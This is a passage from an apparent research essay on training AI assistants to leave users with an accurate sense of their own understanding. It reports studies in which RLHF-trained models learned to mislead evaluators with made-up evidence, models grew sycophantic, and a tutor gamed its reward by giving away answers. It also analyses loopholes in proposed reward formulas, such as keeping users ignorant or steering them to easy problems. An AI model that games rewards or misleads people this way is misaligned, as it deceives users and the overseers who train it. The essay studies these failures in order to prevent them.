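| Amanlou and colleagues | Unaided quizzes and exam | Ratings of understanding |
| Eleftheriou and colleagues | One graded answer per task | A rating of understanding |

### Simulated users

A language model playing the user may not be a reliable substitute for human participants, even though a trial with several hundred people is slow and expensive. A developer could tell the model to act like a homeowner who knows nothing about heat pumps, have it talk to the assistant, and then ask it to forecast its test score before taking the test. But because the model already knows about heat pumps, its unaided score depends on how well it pretends not to, and its forecast depends on how it imagines such a homeowner would feel.

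Models are bad at simulating people with limited knowledge. Balog and Bakken (2026), in *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough*, compared simulated pupils with 2,359 real ones on reading tests in Norway. Real pupils got 69% of the answers right. Six models told to answer like a typical 10- or 11-year-old, who might make mistakes, got 96% to 98%. Random guessing matched the spread of real pupils' scores more closely than any of the models did, and within a model family the stronger model was usually less realistic. Limiting how much of the text a model could keep in a simulated memory narrowed the gap between simulated and real pupils.

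For self-knowledge, it matters just as much how the simulated person fails. *KnowledgeGain* (2026), which uses simulated readers to improve science news, compares their answers with those of real readers:

| | Right | Wrong | "Don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real readers | 35% | 41% | 24% |
| Model answering directly | 92% | 8% | 0% |
| Model with a persona, limited memory and a "don't know" option | 53% | 9% | 39% |
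| Full simulator | 39% | 31% | 30% |

Giving the model less knowledge and letting it admit ignorance produced the simulated reader in the third row, which recognizes what it doesn't know better than all but a few real readers do. When it answers, it is right 86% of the time, compared with 46% for real readers. The full simulator comes much closer to real readers, but it still produces too many "don't know" responses and too few wrong answers. A developer who relied on it could underestimate how many users will confidently get something wrong.

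Simulated users are also too easy to correct. *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (2026) gave seven models a misconception to act out and then different kinds of feedback. The models abandoned the misconception about equally often whether or not the feedback addressed it. A real person who thinks a heat pump works like a toaster may still think so after a long, accurate explanation, and the trial has to detect such failures.

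The evidence on confidence itself is thinner. Borchers, Vie and Azevedo (2026), in *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud*, asked GPT-4.1 to predict whether chemistry students would get their next step right. Its average prediction was 69%, although the students succeeded on only about 36% of steps, and it rose to 83% when the model was given more information about the problem. This resembles human overconfidence but probably has a different cause. Borchers and colleagues compare it to the way experts forget what beginners find hard. GPT-4.1 was also barely better than chance at predicting which steps would succeed. The data came from only ten students, who did not make such predictions themselves.

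*Judgments of learning distinguish humans from large language models in predicting memory* (Huff and Ulakci, 2025) directly compared people's forecasts with those of ChatGPT models. People's forecasts reliably predicted which sentences they would remember, and the models' forecasts did not predict this as well. *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (2025) reports that confidence also arises differently in models than in people. Models were less overconfident when they estimated their confidence without answering, which suggests that their confidence is only loosely connected to producing an answer. A model could therefore match people's average overconfidence on one test but respond quite differently from them when the assistant changes.

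There is further reason to be cautious about simulated users. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people and found that the simulated users gave more positive feedback. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found that an AI agent's success rate varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the customer. An error that large would hide the effects of assistants B and C.

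Simulated users can still help a developer find obvious faults before a trial, such as a learning mode that gives away the answer as soon as the user complains. Before using them in place of people, the developer would have to test the same assistants with both groups and show that the simulator reproduces the human forecasts and scores, including for assistants that weren't used to build it. None of these studies has done that. The check would matter even more if the developer planned to train an assistant on the simulator's forecasts, because the assistant could learn to suit a user who gives up every misconception when asked.

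## Making user calibration a training objective

Developers could train an assistant to leave its users with an accurate sense of what they understand. Part of current training may do the opposite. In reinforcement learning, a model generates different responses, and training makes the ones that receive a higher reward more likely. When the reward comes from human ratings, developers usually train a second model to predict which answer people will prefer, and use its scores as the reward. An explanation that only feels clear can then receive as high a reward as one that teaches.

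### What ratings reward

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this kind of training makes wrong answers more convincing. In one task, a small language model answered a question about a long passage and argued for its answer. People who could read the passage had three minutes to decide whether the answer was right. In the other, the model wrote a program, and programmers had ten minutes to test it. Each task used 250 questions, and the evaluators did not know whether an answer came from the model before or after the training.

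| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passage, general preferences between chatbots | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Passage, ratings of similar arguments | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

People approved of the trained models' answers more often, but the answers were hardly more likely to be right. When the reward was based on general preferences, correctness even fell by 1.8 points, according to *The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical analysis of how rewards shape models. The trained models made up more believable evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. When Wen and colleagues rewarded a model for being correct instead, it misled people far less often when it was wrong. This suggests that the reward,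 rather than reinforcement learning in general, was the cause.

The programming result is weaker evidence about ratings because the reward didn't use them. Wen and colleagues instead rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests for each program, because their programmers mostly wrote simple tests. The models were also small by today's standards, and people given more than three minutes might have caught more errors. Above all, the evaluators judged the model's answers, not their own understanding, so the experiment shows that training on approval can make answers more convincing, but not that it makes people overrate what they know.

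Other research has found that raters reward features that don't help them judge an answer, such as agreement with their own views. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) describes work by Sharma and colleagues, who found that people were more likely to prefer responses that matched their existing beliefs. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because the model had become too flattering. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) works out conditions under which a bias in preference data carries over into the trained model's behaviour.

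Raters also seem to penalise expressions of doubt. Zhou and colleagues, cited in *LACIE* (Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, 2024), found that models were worse calibrated after training on human feedback, and attributed this to preference data that penalise hedging. An assistant that says "I'm not sure this applies to stone cottages" gives the boiler owner useful information, but raters may prefer an answer without that caveat.

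There is less evidence on whether raters reward features that don't help them learn. Kobler and colleagues discuss a trial of GPT-4 as a homework tutor in which 91% of students wanted to keep using it. Students' engagement predicted how much they learned, but access to the tutor did not. Their desire to keep using the tutor would therefore have been a poor signal for training a better one.

### The model's confidence and the user's

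An obvious remedy is to train the model to state its own confidence accurately. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) presents a method for this, called RLCR. The model answers a question and states a confidence q between 0 and 1. With c equal to 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong,

Reward = c − (q − c)²

A right answer given with full confidence scores 1. A wrong answer scores -0.81 at 90% confidence and 0 at zero confidence. Training a model on this score substantially improved its calibration across a range of question sets and kept its accuracy high, while ordinary reinforcement learning made calibration worse. *LoVeC* (2025) applies reinforcement learning to the confidence that models state in longer answers.

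More accurate statements of confidence can help users decide when to believe an assistant's answers. *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on how models judge their own knowledge, describes them as crucial to closing the gap between what models know and what people think the models know. But even if an assistant is rightly 99% sure how a heat pump works, that figure doesn't show users whether they could explain it themselves.

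People can even learn calibration less well from a well-calibrated model than from a badly calibrated one. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), 300 novices estimated the probability that white blood cells in pictures were cancerous. They practised with an image classifier that was right 94% of the time, then took a test without it. One group saw the classifier's original probabilities, which were too cautious given its accuracy. A second group saw corrected probabilities, which matched its accuracy and were therefore mostly close to 0% or 100%. A third saw only its verdicts.

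Calibration error fell from 0.063 to 0.041 in the group that saw the cautious probabilities and hardly changed in the other groups. The novices were initially right only about 70% of the time, so confidence that suited the classifier was far too high for them. Li and colleagues' experiment on people adopting an AI's confidence lacked a comparison with an equally accurate but less confident AI. This experiment includes one, and the result fits their explanation. The cautious group did not clearly improve more than the others at telling cancerous cells from healthy ones, so its members may mostly have learned to be less sure of everything.

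An assistant can state its confidence in an answer separately from how well the user is likely to understand the method. For example, it can tell a homeowner that it is nearly certain of a radiator size, but that people who have only read about the method often choose the wrong size for the next room. It should not understate its own confidence, because users would then overrule good advice.

### Rewarding a model for its reader's forecasts

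Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, came closer to training for the user's calibration. They call a model linguistically calibrated if people who read its text can make calibrated forecasts from it. The training works like this:

1. A program takes a trivia question with a known answer and turns it into a request for a paragraph on the subject.
2. The model writes the paragraph, including phrases such as "I estimate a 30% chance".
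3. A reader sees the question and the paragraph, and gives a probability to each possible answer.
4. The program scores the forecast by taking the logarithm of the probability that the reader gave to the right answer.
5. That score is the model's reward.

Suppose the boiler owner asks which refrigerant an old heat pump contains, and the model's best guess is right 70% of the time. If the paragraph leads the reader to put 70% on that guess and 30% on the only alternative, the average score is −0.61. If the model sounds certain and the reader puts 99% on the guess, the score is almost zero when the guess is right but −4.6 when it is wrong. The average is then −1.39, so the model scores better by conveying its doubt.

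Before this training, the model had to learn to express doubt. Band and colleagues sampled many paragraphs from it on each subject and had another model summarise them, with confidence statements based on how often each claim appeared. They then trained the first model to write like the summaries. Asking people for forecasts throughout the later training would have been slow and expensive, so two small models simulated the reader.

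In a test with human readers, people who read paragraphs from the trained model made better-calibrated forecasts than people who read paragraphs from a same-sized model trained only to be factual, and their answers were at least as accurate. With simulated readers, the improvement also carried over to science questions.

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues used a simpler version of the same idea in LACIE. A simulated listener accepted or rejected each answer based on how it sounded, with the answer itself blanked out. Training favoured right answers that the listener accepted and wrong ones that it rejected, and treated an accepted wrong answer as the worst outcome. In a test on 100 trivia questions, people accepted 47% fewer wrong answers from the trained model, without rejecting significantly more right ones. The model also learned to say "I don't know" more often.

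These methods calibrate people's beliefs about the world, or about whether the model is right. Band and colleagues had readers make their forecasts with the paragraph in front of them, and told them to ignore anything they already knew. To calibrate people's judgments of their own understanding, a developer would have to take the text away, let people use everything they know, and ask them to forecast their own success.

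### Tutors rewarded for what students do next

Reinforcement learning can also reward a tutor for its student's results. In *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model to tutor another model playing a student, rewarding the tutor according to how often the student solved the problem afterwards. Other models evaluated the teaching, and the tutor lost points if any of them flagged a problem, such as giving away the solution.

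| Tutor | Rise in problems solved after tutoring (percentage points) | Conversations that gave away the solution |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 11.3 | 29.3% |
| Trained with no penalty | 36.2 | 89.5% |
| Trained with a penalty of 0.75 | 25.3 | 10.6% |
| Trained with a penalty of 1.5 | 21.2 | 5.4% |

Without a penalty, the tutor learned to give away the answer. This earned reward because the simulated student could still see the conversation when it tried the problem, so the reward was closer to an aided score. Giving away the answer would have earned much less reward if the student had been tested on a new problem without the conversation.

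*StudentSim* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained simulated students on real students' records and used a simulator to reward a chess tutor. Eight competitive players then judged the tutor's advice. They found no misleading error in 90.5% of its responses, compared with 75.7% for the tutor before reinforcement learning and 71.6% for one trained with GPT-5.4 playing the student. This tutor's reward also penalized misdescribing the board, so part of the improvement may not come from the better simulator. The players rated the advice, so the study doesn't show whether anyone learned chess from it.

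Fewer studies measure learning in real students. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 88 studies of AI tutoring. Of these, 10 measured human learning, and only one of those tested whether the learning lasted or carried over to new material.

*Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Chung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with results for 770 students who took a five-month programming course at ten high schools in Taipei. All of them could use the same chatbot. Half worked through a fixed series of practice problems, and for the other half an algorithm chose how hard the next problem should be, based partly on the student's conversations with the chatbot. The second group scored 0.15 standard deviations higher on a final exam without AI. The algorithm didn't control what the chatbot said, so the trial doesn't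 show what would happen if a developer trained the chatbot itself on exam results. But the system already estimated what each student could do, so it could also have asked students for their own estimates and pointed out large differences.

None of these rewards depends on what students think they can do, so a tutor could earn a high reward while its students greatly overestimate or underestimate their abilities.

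### An objective for self-knowledge, and its loophole

A developer could build the missing reward from a proper scoring rule, under which honest forecasts do best. After a conversation, the user forecasts the chance p that they will solve a new problem alone. They later try one, and the outcome o is 1 if they succeed and 0 if they fail. The assistant's loss is the Brier score:

Loss = (p − o)²

Suppose the boiler owner has a 60% chance of sizing the next radiator correctly. If the conversation leaves them 90% confident, the expected loss is 0.6 × 0.1² + 0.4 × 0.9² = 0.33. At an accurate 60%, the loss is 0.24. If the assistant discourages them so much that they put their chance at 20%, the loss is 0.40, which is higher than the loss from inflating their confidence by 30 points.

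But the assistant can also get a perfect score by teaching nothing. If the owner has no chance of sizing the radiator correctly and knows it, the forecast and the outcome are both 0, so the loss is 0. Teaching would make the score worse at first. If the owner improves to an even chance and forecasts exactly 50%, the expected loss rises to 0.25 because the outcome is now uncertain. Training on this loss alone would therefore reward an assistant for keeping beginners ignorant and telling them that they can't do the task.

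The objective therefore needs a term for learning. The simplest version adds the outcome itself:

Reward = o − (p − o)²

This is the RLCR formula, with the user's later answer and forecast in place of the model's. If the user's real chance of success is u, the average reward is 2pu − p². For a given u, this is highest when the forecast p equals u, which gives u². With an accurate forecast, the average reward is therefore 0 for a user with no chance of success, 0.36 for one with a 60% chance, and 1 for one who is certain to succeed.

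The next table applies both formulas to the hypothetical assistants from the previous section's trial, assuming that all users in a group make the same forecast and have the same chance of success on each question.

| What people learned from | Forecast | Real chance of success | Brier loss | Reward with learning included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 65% | 60% | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| An assistant that inflates confidence | 80% | 60% | 0.28 | 0.32 |
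| An assistant that teaches well | 70% | 68% | 0.22 | 0.46 |
| An assistant that teaches badly and tells users so | 45% | 45% | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| An assistant that teaches nothing and tells users so | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 |

By Brier loss alone, the assistant that teaches nothing comes first. With learning included, it comes last and the good teacher comes first.

The weight on learning matters because, if success counted for only half a point, raising a beginner from no chance of success to an accurately judged 30% chance would lower the average reward from 0 to −0.06. If success counts for a full point, raising u never lowers the average reward as long as the forecast stays accurate. With a higher weight, more learning could make up for more overconfidence, and no formula can settle how much overconfidence is acceptable in exchange.

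The choice of scoring rule also affects what a model learns. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that the logarithmic score is unsafe in RLCR because its penalties have no limit, so a model could earn a higher reward by giving answers it knows are wrong, with almost no confidence in them. The Brier score avoids this because its penalty never exceeds one point. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) compares models trained on the same forecasting questions with five rules that reward honesty equally, and finds that the models learned to forecast differently.

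The reward has other loopholes. If the assistant can influence which test problem the user gets, it will steer the user toward easy ones, so someone else has to choose the problem. It could also earn high rewards by talking to people who already know the subject. Developers can prevent this by testing everyone beforehand and comparing assistants on similar users. The reward suits only conversations in which people want to learn or will have to act alone, so developers should reward accurate answers in other conversations.

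### The cost of asking people

The main practical difficulty is time. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues simulated eight conversations for each problem and had 10,000 training problems, so using each problem once takes 80,000 conversations. Replacing the simulated student with people, and paying them the $50 that the Middlebury students earned for two sessions, would cost $4 million, which a large AI company could afford. But the method needs fresh conversations each time the model changes. If each round had to wait a week for the unaided test, 100 rounds would take almost two years.

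A developer could shorten this by testing people on the same day, but would then reward explanations that people remember for only an hour. Or it could collect forecasts and scores from several thousand people, train a model to predict them from the conversation, and use the predictions as the reward. Developers already use ratings this way, and this method has the same weakness, because the assistant may learn to produce conversations that look as though they leave people well calibrated. Adak and colleagues describe a general trade-off for tutors, in which immediate rewards are easier to learn from and to exploit, while delayed results are noisier but closer to real learning. The developer would have to keep testing new groups of people and retrain the predictor whenever its predictions drifted from their actual results.

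Simulated users are faster still, but risky, because they tend to give up misconceptions too easily. Even StudentSim may encourage this, because Yang and colleagues score a simulated student's response to guidance by how often it reaches the correct answer, whether or not the real student would have. A tutor trained with such a student gains little reward from checking whether its explanation has worked.

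Paying people according to a proper scoring rule gives them a reason to forecast honestly. Wen and colleagues did not do this in their programming task, where they designed the payments to discourage answers of 50%. But honest forecasts can still be wrong. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* cites research in which neither scoring rules nor feedback on outcomes improved people's calibration, so the assistant has to do more than report the score.

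The data are also sensitive. To calculate the reward, a company has to link a person's conversation to a later test, which creates a record of what they don't know and where they overestimate themselves. An employer could use this record to reject a job applicant, and a seller of risky investments could use it to find customers who wrongly think they understand such investments. Companies could limit the danger by collecting the data only from paid volunteers and deleting the link between the person and the result once they have calculated the reward.

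### Conflict with what users like

An assistant trained for user calibration would sometimes tell people that they understand less than they think, or ask them to try a problem before it helps. If people prefer an assistant that doesn't, a developer who adds a calibration reward to a satisfaction reward may find that the satisfaction reward outweighs it. There would also be more data on satisfaction, because every conversation can produce a rating within seconds but few will ever produce an unaided test score.

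To avoid trading user calibration against ratings, a developer could make calibration a requirement. It would train several versions, discard any that clearly worsened users' self-judgment in a trial, and choose the most popular of the rest. The developer could also ask for ratings later. An owner who has just failed to size a radiator at the cottage may think differently about the explanation that made it seem easy. Nobody seems to have tested whether delayed ratings favour better explanations, but a company could do so by asking the same people to rate an explanation immediately and again later.

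A developer could also state the goal in a public document that describes how it wants its models to behave, such as Anthropic's constitution or OpenAI's Model Spec. To cover user calibration, the document would have to mention people's judgments of their own understanding. Rules about honesty and respect for people's independence are not enough, because an assistant can state its own confidence accurately, leave every decision to the boiler owner, and still let them set off for the cottage believing they can size ten radiators alone. A suitable rule might read, "When people are about to rely on their own understanding, help them find out whether it is good enough." Outsiders could then test whether the assistant does this.
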